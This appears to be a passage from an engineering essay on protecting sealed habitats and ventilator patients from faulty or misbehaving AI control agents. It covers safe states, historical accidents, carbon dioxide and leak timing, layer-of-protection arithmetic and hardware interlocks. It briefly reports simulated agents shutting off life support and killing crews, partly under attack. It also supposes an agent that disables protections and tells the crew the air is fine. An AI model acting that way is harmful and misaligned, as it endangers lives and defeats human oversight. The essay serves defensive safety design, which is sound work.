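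Functions also need the right level of detail. NASA suggests "maintain tank pressure" as a good entry. "Operate the pressure relief valve" is too narrow, because the analyst would repeat the same work for every valve and sensor on the tank, and "maintain attitude control" is too broad, because it covers several systems with little in common. For a cabin, "keep oxygen between 17 and 21 kilopascals where people are" would be about right, but "run life support" would be too broad.

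The finished list makes it possible to identify hazardous commands. NASA counts any command that disables a must-work function, enables a must-not-work function or removes an inhibit. It also warns that software can bundle several commands into one stored script and remove every inhibit in a single action, so its analysts search all the scripts on board and on the ground for such combinations. That search cannot be complete with an AI agent, which may write new scripts later, but the list of dangerous outcomes still holds.

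### When switching off is the wrong answer

Chemical plants are mostly designed to shut down when in doubt. A typical feed valve on a reactor has a spring that pushes it closed and compressed air that holds it open. If a wire breaks, the air line bursts or the control computer fails, the spring closes the valve and the feed stops. Nobody has to diagnose the fault, because nearly every fault has the same result.

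The rule works because a stopped chemical plant can usually sit idle for a month without hurting anyone. Even there it has exceptions, since some reactions keep producing heat after the feed stops, so the cooling has to continue.

Turning everything off does not make a sealed cabin safe, because the people inside keep using oxygen and exhaling carbon dioxide, and they can survive that way for only a limited time. Similarly, a ventilator that stops at any sign of a fault will kill a patient who cannot breathe without it. NASA requires safety-critical software to be able to put a system into a safe state, but that helps only if the designers have identified one.

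The same problem affects the obvious response to a misbehaving AI agent, which is to disconnect it. Disconnection may be a safe state for the agent, but it is unsafe for the scrubber fan the agent was running unless something simpler keeps the fan turning.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the operating reactors shut down automatically. Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. Immediately after shutdown, this heat is still 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power.

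Unit 1 had an isolation condenser to remove that heat. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of water, condenses, and flows back into the reactor by gravity, without a pump. According to the American Nuclear Society, the tank holds enough water for about eight hours before someone has to refill it.

The condenser's pipes carried reactor steam outside the containment vessel, so a burst pipe would have released radioactive steam. The designers therefore added isolation valves and a circuit that would close them if it detected a burst or if control power was lost. This was sound fail-safe design for keeping radioactive steam in, but closing was the worst thing the valves could do for cooling the fuel.

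Less than an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its AC and battery power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the power loss closed the isolation valves almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. Nuclear Engineering International reports that TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded the valves had not shut fully. By October the water in one of the two tanks had fallen from its normal 80 per cent to 65 per cent with no sign of a leak, so the condenser must have removed some heat. It removed far too little, and the fuel was melting by the night of the earthquake.

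The automatic closure was only one reason the condenser stood idle. Before the tsunami, operators had been turning it on and off by hand because it cooled the reactor faster than their procedures allowed, and it happened to be off when the water arrived. The power failure then left them unable to restart it from the control room or see which valves were open. When some battery power returned that evening, indicator lamps showed two valves closed. The operators opened them at 6:18 pm and steam came out of the condenser, but seven minutes later they closed one again because they worried that the condenser's tank was short of water.

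### The fire-suppression gas on the Nerpa

A protective device at Fukushima stopped something that had to keep running, and a protective system on the Russian submarine Nerpa ran when it should have stayed off.

The submarine Nerpa was on trials in the Sea of Japan on 8 November 2008, with 208 people aboard, when its firefighting system released gas into occupied compartments even though there was no fire. According to TASS, 20 people died, 17 of them civilians from the team testing the submarine, and another 38 were poisoned by freon and tetrachloroethylene, a toxic solvent. This kind of gas puts out a fire quickly, but in a closed compartment it also displaces the air people need.

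Nobody has firmly established what set the system off. DW's *Naval Accident* (2008) reported that, the day after the accident, a navy spokesman said only that it had gone off "unsanctioned". Investigators later blamed a petty officer, Dmitry Grobov, saying he had pressed the buttons out of boredom while on watch. Digges (2008) relays a different account from the newspaper *Kommersant*, in which Grobov was suspected of tripping the system by entering a wrong temperature for the living quarters. Digges adds that this left many of the survivors' questions unanswered.

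The courts did not settle whether a person had triggered the release. A jury acquitted Grobov and the submarine's commander in 2011 after concluding that investigators had failed to prove it. A higher court ordered a retrial, and a second jury acquitted both men in April 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Sailors Cleared in Nerpa Submarine Disaster* (2013).

The uncertainty matters less to a designer than it did to the court, because under either account of Grobov's actions, one person at one console could fill an occupied compartment with lethal gas, and if both accounts are wrong, a fault could do it without him. A system that allows any of these does not meet the IAASS requirement for three independent inhibits in spacecraft. One such inhibit might be a hand-operated valve on the gas line that the crew keep closed while people are working in the compartment and open when they leave.

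### Safe for which function, and when

A safe state has to be defined for a function in a particular situation, not for a device. Whether a valve should fail open or closed depends on what else is happening. The Fukushima valves needed to be closed if a pipe had burst, but open if the pipes were intact and the reactor was hot. Holding back the Nerpa's gas was right with people present and no fire, but would have been wrong in a burning, empty compartment.

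Process engineers' habit of writing down a safe state for each safety function is worth copying here. Kenexis, a plant safety consultancy, advises them to do this and warns that it is much harder than most people would expect.

NASA works through a case where two functions conflict. If two of three smoke detectors indicate a fire for five consecutive readings, the software stops all oxygen flow into the cabin, including from backups. NASA accepts deliberately disabling this must-work function because, in this example, lack of oxygen would take an hour and a half to injure anyone, whereas a fire spreads very fast. If the alarm is false, the crew have time to put on suits and restart the oxygen to them by hand. Cutting off oxygen this quickly would be reckless if people had only two minutes of air.

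If the safe state depends on the situation, an AI agent that reports the situation can control the equipment. An agent that can declare a fire can make the protective system cut off the oxygen, even when every device works as designed. The fire signal should therefore come from smoke detectors wired to the oxygen valve, with no input that the agent can write to. NASA's reasoning also assumes that a false alarm happens once and that the oxygen then stays on, which would not have been true for many of Habdank's agents.

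### Carbon dioxide after the scrubbers stop

How long people have is something a designer can often calculate on a single page. Take a sealed cabin in space, with a volume of 90 cubic metres, a total pressure of 55 kilopascals (kPa) and four people aboard. Suppose the carbon dioxide scrubbers stop while the fans keep the air well mixed. The partial pressure of carbon dioxide then rises at a rate of

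nRT / V

where *n* is the number of moles the crew exhale per hour, *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), *T* is the temperature and *V* is the volume.

NASA's planning average is about 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide per person per day, so four people exhale 4.16 kg a day. A mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams, so that is 94.5 moles a day, or 3.9 an hour. At 22 °C (295 kelvin), the formula gives 107 pascals an hour, roughly 0.1 kPa or 0.8 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

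The formula does not include the cabin's total pressure, but that pressure affects any sensor reading in parts per million. NASA's carbon dioxide cap of 3,950 parts per million assumes sea-level pressure, where it equals a partial pressure of 0.4 kPa, or 3 mmHg. In a cabin at 55 kPa, the same partial pressure would read as about 7,300 parts per million. Alarms and limits should therefore use partial pressure.

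If the scrubbers had been holding carbon dioxide in the cabin at 0.27 kPa (2 mmHg), the times would be as follows. The two emergency limits come from the exposure limits that NASA adopted in 2008.

| Carbon dioxide level | Partial pressure | Time after scrubbers stop |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's cap for normal operation | 0.4 kPa | A little over 1 hour |
| NASA's emergency limit for 24 hours' exposure | 1.3 kPa | 10 hours |
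| NASA's emergency limit for 1 hour's exposure | 2.0 kPa | 16 hours |
| Severe breathlessness, headache and confusion likely | 5 kPa | 44 hours |

The crew would exceed the everyday limit almost at once but have most of a day before the air became dangerous. Habdank's simulated habitat had the same total volume and number of people. The crew deaths there within two days are consistent with this range, although the agent had also stopped the oxygen and ventilation.

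Two of the inputs may be too optimistic. The exhalation figure is a daily average, but a person doing hard physical work, as a crew might while repairing a scrubber, can produce several times as much carbon dioxide. The starting level may also be too low. If an agent had let carbon dioxide drift up to 1.3 kPa before the scrubbers failed, ten of those hours would already be gone. A designer should start the calculation from the highest level the system allows, rather than the usual one.

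Oxygen lasts longer. At 55 kPa, breathing ordinary air, which is 21 per cent oxygen, would be like living at 4,900 metres, so this example uses 34 per cent oxygen, or 18.7 kPa. Four people use about 3.3 kg of oxygen a day, which lowers its partial pressure by about 0.12 kPa an hour. After roughly three days it would reach 10 kPa, where people who have not adapted to altitude become seriously impaired. Carbon dioxide would incapacitate the four people before then. The hour and a half in NASA's fire example evidently applies to a much smaller reserve, so it should not be reused for other designs.

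### A hole of one square centimetre

A leak leaves far less time. When air escapes into a vacuum, it leaves the hole at the speed of sound and cannot go faster, a condition called choked flow. The rate of loss is then proportional to the pressure that remains in the cabin, so the pressure *P* falls exponentially from its starting value *P₀*:

P = P₀ · e^(−t/τ), with τ = V / (0.685 · A · √(R′T))

Here *A* is the area of the hole and *R′* is the gas constant per kilogram of cabin air, about 283 joules per kilogram per kelvin for this mixture. The factor 0.685 comes from the thermal properties of air. For a hole of one square centimetre, the time constant *τ* is about 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes.

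That is the time for the pressure to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value, and people would be incapacitated sooner. After about 37 minutes, the cabin's oxygen would be down to 11.4 kPa, comparable to being at 5,500 metres without acclimatisation. People's judgement suffers at that height, and they often don't notice. After about 64 minutes, the oxygen would reach 8 kPa, and the crew would soon lose consciousness. Nitrogen bubbles forming in the body could disable someone earlier.

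The calculation assumes an ideal hole. A real one with sharp edges passes perhaps 60 to 85 per cent as much air, which would lengthen the time constant to between 90 minutes and two hours. Gas from the cabin's tanks would give people more time until the tanks ran out. A designer should still use the shorter, ideal figure, because the shape of the hole can't be known in advance.

The time is inversely proportional to the area of the opening. If an agent opens a vent valve five centimetres across, the area is about twenty times larger, the time constant drops below four minutes, and the oxygen falls to 8 kPa in a little over three minutes. Venting therefore belongs among the must-not-work functions, and the valve should stay shut when its power fails. IAASS likewise requires every inhibit to keep its state if its circuit loses power.

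These times also limit what an agent can usefully supervise. NASA requires safety-critical software to respond to an abnormal condition quickly enough to prevent the hazardous event. An agent that checked the cabin every four hours, as Habdank's did, would have about ten chances to notice a failed scrubber before anyone became severely ill, but the leak could start and kill the crew between two checks.

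### A patient on a ventilator

The same calculation, a store divided by its rate of use, applies when a ventilator stops and the patient is paralysed by drugs or injury. The store is now the oxygen in the patient's lungs. A paralysed adult lying down has around 2 litres of gas left in the lungs after breathing out. On ordinary air, about an eighth of that gas, or 0.25 litres, is oxygen. A resting body uses about 0.25 litres of oxygen a minute.

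The lungs hold about one minute's supply of oxygen. The blood holds more, but the body can use only part of it before the brain runs short of oxygen, and permanent injury can follow within a few minutes. Breathing pure oxygen before breathing stops can extend the safe period to around eight minutes in a healthy adult. Patients in intensive care usually gain less time because their lungs are damaged and hold less gas.

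The cabin crew have roughly five hundred times as long after a scrubber failure as this patient has. The crew could read the manual, discuss what to do and wait until the next day to decide. Neither a plan that involves phoning an engineer nor an alarm that an AI agent has to interpret first would help the patient. Whether a person can take over in time depends on how quickly an override has to work.

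### Where poor mixing shortens the time

All the cabin figures assume that the fans keep working. If the ventilation stops along with the scrubbers, a person can use up the good air nearby while the air elsewhere in the cabin is still good. The problem is worse in weightlessness because warm exhaled breath does not rise and drift away.

If someone sleeps in a closed compartment of 2 cubic metres with no airflow, carbon dioxide rises by about 0.8 kPa an hour and reaches 5 kPa in about six hours, compared with 44 hours in the open cabin. A sleeper exhales carbon dioxide at perhaps two thirds of the daily average rate, but the compartment has only a forty-fifth of the cabin's volume. Some air would leak in around the door, so reaching 5 kPa would take longer than six hours. But the person is asleep, and the sensor in the main cabin would show nothing unusual.

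In a leak, the danger is being shut in with the hole. Fans make little difference, because pressure evens out quickly within one space. But if someone has sealed off an 18-cubic-metre section with the hole in it, the time constant for that section falls from 75 minutes to 15. People on the other side of the hatch are safe, while anyone shut in with the hole has about 13 minutes until the oxygen reaches 8 kPa. An automatic hatch therefore needs to detect where people are before it closes, or anyone shut in needs a way to open it.

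Cooling depends on mixing too, and on how much metal is in the cabin. Suppose the crew and equipment together give off 2.4 kilowatts of heat, and the air and a tonne of aluminium fittings absorb it. The temperature rises by about 9 °C an hour and passes 40 °C in two hours. Switching off 2 kilowatts of equipment slows the rise to 1.5 °C an hour, provided the fans and scrubbers stay on.

### The working table

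The table covers both the cabin and the ventilator. Its times apply only to these examples, and a different volume, crew or valve would need a new calculation. Some functions have two rows because their safe state depends on the situation.

| Function and situation | Dangerous direction | Safe state | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | Stopping | Running, at a reduced rate if necessary | 16 hours to NASA's one-hour limit; 44 hours to severe symptoms |
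| Ventilation of sleeping compartments | Stopping | Running | About 6 hours in a closed 2-cubic-metre compartment |
| Oxygen supply, no fire | Too little, or enough to raise the fire risk | Steady flow that matches what the crew use | About 3 days if the supply stops |
| Oxygen supply, fire in the cabin | Continuing to feed the fire | Off to the cabin, on to masks or suits | Possibly under a minute for the fire |
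| Cabin vent valve, people inside | Opening | Shut, and staying shut without power | About 3 minutes for a 5-centimetre valve |
| Hatch, 1-square-centimetre leak | Staying open, or closing with someone on the wrong side | Closed, with everyone on the sound side | 37 minutes to impaired judgement; 64 minutes to near-unconsciousness |
| Fire-suppression gas, people present and no fire | Release | Held back | Minutes |
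| Fire-suppression gas, fire in an empty compartment | Failure to release | Released, with the compartment sealed | Minutes, as the fire spreads |
| Cabin cooling | Stopping | Running, with non-essential equipment off | About 2 hours to 40 °C at 2.4 kilowatts |
| Ventilator, paralysed patient | Stopping, or pressure high enough to injure the lungs | Simple breaths at a fixed rate and limited pressure | About 1 minute to a steep fall in oxygen; a few more to brain injury |

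## Working out how much protection is needed

A designer may know that the cabin's scrubbers must keep running, and that the crew have most of a day if the scrubbers stop, but still not know whether one interlock is enough. Engineers at many chemical plants answer the same question with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several companies developed the method in the 1990s, and engineers have probably used it several million times since, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell, who were among the method's originators, expect its results to be accurate to within about a factor of ten, and only when analysts follow the rules.

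### From a cause to a frequency

In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) uses the example of a petrol tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield in England in 2005 and caused a huge explosion. The analyst starts with one accident and one cause, which engineers call the initiating event. Here the tank overflows because somebody has opened the valves to the wrong tank. If workers fill tanks 50 times a year and make this mistake once in 200 fills, it happens 0.25 times a year.

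Next come the independent layers that could stop the overflow. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does nothing when needed. An alarm that prompts an operator to act gets a PFD of 0.1. Suppose a separate automatic shut-off gets 0.01. The analyst multiplies:

accident frequency = cause frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ = 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00025 a year

That is one overflow in 4,000 years. If the owner's tolerable frequency is lower, the designer adds a layer or improves one and repeats the calculation.

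The alarm's credit depends on what causes the overflow. It reduces the risk from a wrong valve by a factor of ten but gives no protection against a stuck gauge, because it reads the same gauge that the operators use to control filling and so stays silent. Chambers's main point is that the analyst has to work through every credible cause, typically three to five of them, and add up the results, because designing for the worst cause alone underestimates the risk.

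No formula gives the tolerable frequency. Ed Marszal, a member of the American standards committee, explains in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* that some countries set numerical limits on the risk of death to people outside a plant, but the United States does not. Many countries expect owners to keep reducing risk until the cost becomes disproportionate to the benefit. For the 90-cubic-metre cabin, we assume a target of one fatal loss of breathable air in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. An owner might well want a stricter target, since a single accident could kill all four people.

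### Safety integrity levels

Engineers sort protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the last. Lundteigen and Kvam (2025) define the levels in two ways, one for functions that rarely have to act and one for those that act often or all the time.

| Level | PFD, for rare demands | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
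|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these functions. In the first edition, IEC (2003) tells designers to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can, because SIL 4 performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. Changing the process or adding other layers of protection is usually better.

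IEC 61511 lets analysts credit an ordinary control system with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten (a PFD of 0.1), unless the owner builds it to the same standard as a safety system. Analysts also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. Marszal concedes that this limit is pessimistic, since it implies about ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 control loops. He defends it partly because people often change ordinary control loops without formal review.

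The cap also limits how many times one control system can be counted in a calculation. Kenexis explains that under the 2016 edition, a control system that causes the problem can supply only one protective layer against it, and that layer needs its own sensors and outputs. A hot standby, a spare controller that takes over when the first one fails, does not count as independent because it shares parts with the first controller and never takes over if nothing detects the failure.

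The designer should credit an AI agent with no more risk reduction than an ordinary control system. If the agent switched off the scrubbers, it should get no credit for detecting that the air is getting worse. A second copy of the same model, watching the first, resembles the hot standby, because both copies can misread the same message in the same way. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the parent standard, IEC 61508, recommends against using AI in protective functions at SIL 2 and above, partly because AI makes behaviour harder to predict and verify.

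### How often one device fails when needed

A relay that has seized looks exactly like one that is waiting to act. Nobody finds out until a test or an emergency, so the important quantities are the rate of hidden dangerous failures, λ, and the time between tests, τ. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device is dead is close to zero. It then climbs in almost a straight line and reaches about λτ just before the next test. The average is half of that:

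PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the example of a component with 2 hidden failures per million hours and a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The formula gives

PFD = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876

or about 0.009, just inside SIL 2. Put another way, the device is dead for an average of 77 hours a year without anyone knowing. Testing it every six months would halve both figures. An owner with one such device could hardly check the failure rate from experience, since about 56 yearly tests would pass before one found a failure.

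A protective function usually needs a sensor, some logic and a valve or switch. It fails if any of them fails, so their PFDs add. Three parts at 0.00876 each come to 0.026, which is only SIL 1. In the cabin example below, the failure rate of 2 per million hours has to cover all the parts together.

The calculation should also cover people's mistakes. Pressure relief valves often have a shut-off valve beside them for maintenance, and a relief valve can't work if somebody leaves the shut-off valve closed. Bridges and colleagues cite company studies in which the relief valves had a PFD of 0.001 to 0.02, while the chance of finding the shut-off valve closed was 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag saying it was sealed open. If a similar mistake left the cabin's interlock switched off 2 per cent of the time, its PFD would rise from 0.009 to about 0.029.

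### Why a second device helps less than it should

The obvious remedy is to fit two devices, either of which can do the job. If they fail independently, the PFD of the pair is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.0001. (Simply squaring 0.00876 gives a slightly lower figure, but it ignores the fact that both devices are most likely to be dead at the same time, just before their yearly test.)

Real pairs also suffer common-cause failures, in which one event, such as damp or a bad calibration, disables both devices. The simplest model assumes that a fraction β of all hidden failures is of this kind:

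PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 0.00009 and the second is 0.00044. The pair's PFD is therefore about 0.0005, and more than four fifths of it comes from common-cause failures. Adding the second device makes the protection about 17 times better, compared with 86 times if the two devices were fully independent. A third identical device would barely help, because the common-cause term of 0.00044 would remain.

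Even 5 per cent may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed fractions of 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's handbook. The table applies some of their values to the pair above.

| Common-cause fraction | Where the fraction comes from | PFD of the pair | Band |
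|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full independence | 0.0001 | SIL 3 |
| 5% | Handbook value for valves | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 11% | Field data, relief valves | 0.0010 | SIL 2, narrowly |
| 15% | Field data, gas detectors and process sensors | 0.0014 | SIL 2 |
| 20% | Field data, fire dampers | 0.0018 | SIL 2 |

The rates varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. This suggests that design and maintenance can reduce the fraction.

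### The arithmetic for the cabin

Suppose the agent orders the scrubbers off. The first layer is a hardwired interlock that turns them back on when carbon dioxide passes a fixed limit, with a PFD of 0.009. The second is a backup scrubber with its own sensor and battery, at 0.01. The third is the crew, who might notice the problem and start a scrubber by hand, at 0.1. Assume one unsafe command a year. The frequency of a fatal loss of air is then

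1 × 0.009 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000009

or about nine in a million a year, just inside the target.

The crew's factor of 0.1 counts only if they find out that something is wrong. If the carbon dioxide reading reaches them through a display that the agent controls, an agent that has wrongly switched off the scrubbers may also wrongly report that the air is fine. The crew then can't be counted as protection, just as the alarm on the stuck gauge can't. Without their factor of 0.1, the risk rises tenfold, to about nine in 100,000 a year, and the design misses its target by a wide margin. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), an early application of LOPA to people working with AI, makes the related point that adding human actions can backfire because each one is tied to a failure of the AI.

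A carbon dioxide gauge on the wall with its own battery would restore the credit, provided it also sounds an alarm and the crew have practised responding. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count a work group only once in any scenario, so a crew of four counts as one layer of protection.

Doubling the interlock instead may be enough, depending on the share of failures that are common-cause. If the share is 5 per cent, the two interlocks and the backup scrubber reduce the risk to about five in a million without any help from the crew. At 15 per cent, the risk is 14 in a million, which misses the target.

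All these figures cover only one cause, the agent. Suppose the scrubber fan also breaks down once in ten years. The interlock can't restart a broken fan, so only the backup and the crew remain, and the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 100 in a million a year. That is eleven times the agent's contribution, even with full credit for the crew, and a designer preoccupied with the AI could easily miss it.

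### What an agent does to the assumptions

The rate of one unsafe command a year was an assumption, and there is little evidence for it. Habdank's 38 full-length episodes without an attack add up to 152 simulated days. No shutdown occurred in that time, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about seven a year. It would take about three years without an unsafe command to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one a year, and 34 years to show that it is as low as the 10⁻⁵ per hour that IEC 61511 allows for ordinary control. The supplier would have replaced the model long before then. Under attack, some models gave the unsafe command in every episode, so the rate would depend on how often an attacker got through.

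An agent may also keep sending a command that the interlock blocks. The simple formula is meant for functions that face no more than about one demand a year, and the cabin is already at that limit. Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that when demands are frequent, any dangerous failure of the protective function may lead to an accident. An agent that sends the command all day, or that can tell when the interlock has failed and waits until then, will get through every time the interlock fails.

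For a simple physical device, though, an agent that tries constantly is only about twice as likely to get through as one that tries once a year at a random time. The cabin's interlock has 0.0175 hidden failures a year, so the first agent would get past it about once in 57 years and the second about once in 114. The difference is this small because a working relay blocks the thousandth command as reliably as the first, apart from wear. This assumes that when the backup scrubber starts, somebody investigates and repairs the interlock. If the crew merely reset it, as the Therac-20's users kept replacing fuses, the agent can go on trying until the backup fails too.

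The assumption of independence is much more fragile. LOPA multiplies the PFDs, which is valid only if the failure of one layer doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. An agent with wide access could switch off the scrubbers, run down the backup's battery and tell the crew to ignore the alarm. An agent told to save power might do the first two within the same hour without intending any harm.

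Let *c* be the chance that an agent which gives the unsafe command has also defeated every layer. With one command a year, the frequency of a fatal loss of air becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.000009

If *c* is 1 per cent, the expected rate is about one fatal accident a century, more than a thousand times the original estimate. To meet the target, *c* has to be about one in a million, and demonstrating that by experiment would take around three million trials without a failure. Habdank ran 893 episodes in the whole study.

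Bridges and colleagues say that analysts cannot use LOPA if the layers are not independent. They recommend fault trees or event trees, which trace combinations of failures. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend modelling overlapping controls on AI agents together. They follow a system through states such as "compromised", "detected" and "contained", and measure a set of controls by how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe before a deadline. In their warehouse robot example, which uses illustrative inputs, the controls cut the probability of catastrophe within three quarters of a second by a factor of about 1.5, to 51 per cent. Such a model handles dependence correctly, but analysts still have to supply a value for *c*.

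### Pessimistic numbers or deterministic protection

One response is to keep using LOPA but with pessimistic inputs. The method never required much trust in the controller, which it treats mainly as a source of failures. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* even assumes that something in the control system is always going wrong. An analyst can make the same assumption about an agent, give no credit to software limits, and credit the crew only if they have their own gauge. LOPA also helps analysts direct effort to the right place. In the cabin, the calculation showed that a broken fan mattered more than the AI and that a cheap gauge might be worth more than a second interlock, which a simple rule requiring two barriers would not have shown.

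The alternative is deterministic protection, in which no command the agent can send, in any order and any number of times, produces the dangerous state while the hardware is intact. Engineers establish this by tracing wires, pipes and access rights, without estimating how the agent will behave. The argument for this approach is that any failure rate for an agent would be largely invented but would look authoritative in a spreadsheet. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25 is a good example. The IEC acknowledges that engineers can judge many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively, and the 2016 edition deals with deliberate attacks through a separate security assessment. Even *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which favours a probabilistic scheme for AI agents, concedes that the field is producing safety mechanisms faster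 than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

A pessimistic estimate works well for the frequency of unsafe commands, since even an agent that issues them constantly only doubles the risk from the interlock, but any pessimistic value for *c* would dominate the sum. The designer therefore has to make *c* zero by building the system so that the agent has no way to reach the interlock, the backup's battery or the wall gauge. LOPA can then assess the remaining risk, which comes mostly from random hardware failures.

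For the cabin, this means assuming that the agent continuously orders the scrubbers off. The risk is then 0.0175 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 18 in a million a year, nearly twice the target. Testing the interlock more often would not help, because under constant demand its failures are apparent at once. If the backup's PFD of 0.01 is based on yearly testing, testing every six months would reduce the risk to about nine in a million a year.

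### Counting failures instead

NASA has long used a rule that doesn't require estimating probabilities. Its standard for crewed spacecraft requires a system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event and without relying on emergency equipment. Fire extinguishers, breathing masks and pressure suits don't count toward this requirement, because they respond to a hazard that has already begun and may not be able to contain it. Masks in the cabin are still well worth having. The backup scrubber would count only if it were a normal part of the life support system.

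The system must also survive at least one inadvertent operator action, even when something else has already failed. NASA defines an operator as a human, so the status of an AI agent is unclear. If a designer classes the agent's bad command as a software failure, the command can count as the one failure the rule covers, and the cabin needs to survive it only when everything else is working. Treating the agent as an operator is safer, because the cabin must then survive the command and a hardware failure together. The cabin does survive both, since the backup still runs if the agent orders the scrubbers off when the interlock has failed.

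The stricter IAASS rule requires a must-work function to survive any two failures. The cabin doesn't meet this rule, because if the main fan breaks and the backup scrubber fails, nothing removes the carbon dioxide, and the interlock can't help. It needs a third way to remove the gas. The LOPA analysis also showed this weakness, but only because somebody thought to include the broken fan.

Counting failures treats a valve likely to fail once a century the same as one likely to fail every month. It can also reward useless backups. NASA warns that identical backups may all fail in the same unexpected conditions, and that even dissimilar ones will fail together if they get their power through one conduit and it is cut. The agency therefore also requires spacecraft to meet probabilistic targets, but it insists that calculated values alone cannot show that a system is safe. It exempts a few items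 from needing backups, such as the walls of the pressure vessel, for which a spare is impractical and engineers rely on extra strength.

Either approach depends on a clear statement of what can go wrong. NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) calls for a "failure hypothesis", which sets out the kinds of failure a system will tolerate, how many, and how long they last. Its categories fit an AI agent well. They include wrong data, actions at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and "asymmetric" failures, in which different observers see different behaviour, as when an agent orders a fan off but tells the crew it is running. For the cabin, a suitable hypothesis would be that the agent may send any command available to it, in any order, any number of times and for as long as people live there, while any one piece of hardware is broken.

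## Building the interlock in hardware

If an agent may send any command at any time, an interlock must rely on something that no command can change, such as air pressure, a spring or the current in a dedicated wire. Most such devices are simple, old designs, so engineers know a good deal about how they fail.

### Springs, stops and doors

In a cabin at 55 kPa, the air exerts 5.5 newtons on a relief valve disc of one square centimetre, and a spring holds the valve shut. If the spring gives way at 60 kPa, the open valve releases about 50 kilograms of air an hour into space. The designer can put a fixed restriction in the gas supply lines that keeps the total flow below 50 kilograms an hour, so the agent cannot burst the cabin even by opening every supply valve at once. A larger relief valve would release gas faster, but it would also be a larger hole if it stuck open, and a five-centimetre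 one would leave the crew about three minutes.

Pressure from outside can also buckle a hull built to hold air in. *Designing For Human Presence in Space* (Wieland, 2005) lists both over-pressure and under-pressure relief valves on the International Space Station and on Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the Space Shuttle.

A mechanical stop is a peg or collar that limits how far a valve can move. On the cabin's oxygen valve, a stop could leave a gap that always passes 0.14 kilograms an hour, the amount four people use. The valve's motor has to be too weak to break the stop. A stop protects only its own valve, so the agent must not be able to close another valve upstream.

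A pressure-held door needs no lock because it opens inwards and the air inside presses it against its frame. At a pressure difference of 55 kPa, the force on a door of 0.8 square metres is about 4.5 tonnes, and even at 1 kPa it is 80 kilograms. Submarine escape hatches work the same way, but the sea presses them shut from outside, so they cannot open until the pressure in the escape chamber matches that of the water. A door held shut by air pressure inside will not stay sealed if the pressure outside is higher.

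### The clamp on the Byford Dolphin

On 5 November 1983, four divers were in chambers pressurised to nine atmospheres on the deck of the Byford Dolphin, a drilling rig in the Norwegian North Sea. Two had just come up in a diving bell and climbed into the chambers through a short passage called the trunk. A clamp held the bell to the trunk. The crew were supposed to shut the doors at both ends of the trunk, let its air out slowly and only then open the clamp.

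Somebody on deck opened the clamp while the trunk was still under pressure and the chamber door was open. At that pressure difference, air pushes on an opening 60 centimetres across with a force of about 23 tonnes. The blast threw the bell across the deck. All four divers and one of the two men working outside died, and the other man was severely injured.

Investigators blamed human error. Nobody knows whether the man at the clamp misheard an instruction, received a wrong one or acted on his own. The crew had reportedly been working for more than 12 hours, and their 1975 equipment had no interlock on the clamp, Energy Voice reported in 2023. Bryan McGlinchy, diving manager at the International Marine Contractors Association, told the publication that the mistake "could have happened to anyone in the absence of an interlock". Norwegian rules requiring interlocks were coming into force before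 the accident but did not yet cover all existing equipment. The authorities reportedly made the rules final for every bell system a month after the accident.

Drass' *Brochure Interlocking Mechanism* (2017) describes a stainless steel interlock with an inlet, an outlet and a vent. The inlet stays shut and the outlet stays open unless the operator has fully engaged the mechanism. Gas therefore can't enter the vessel through the interlock, and any gas left inside escapes audibly.

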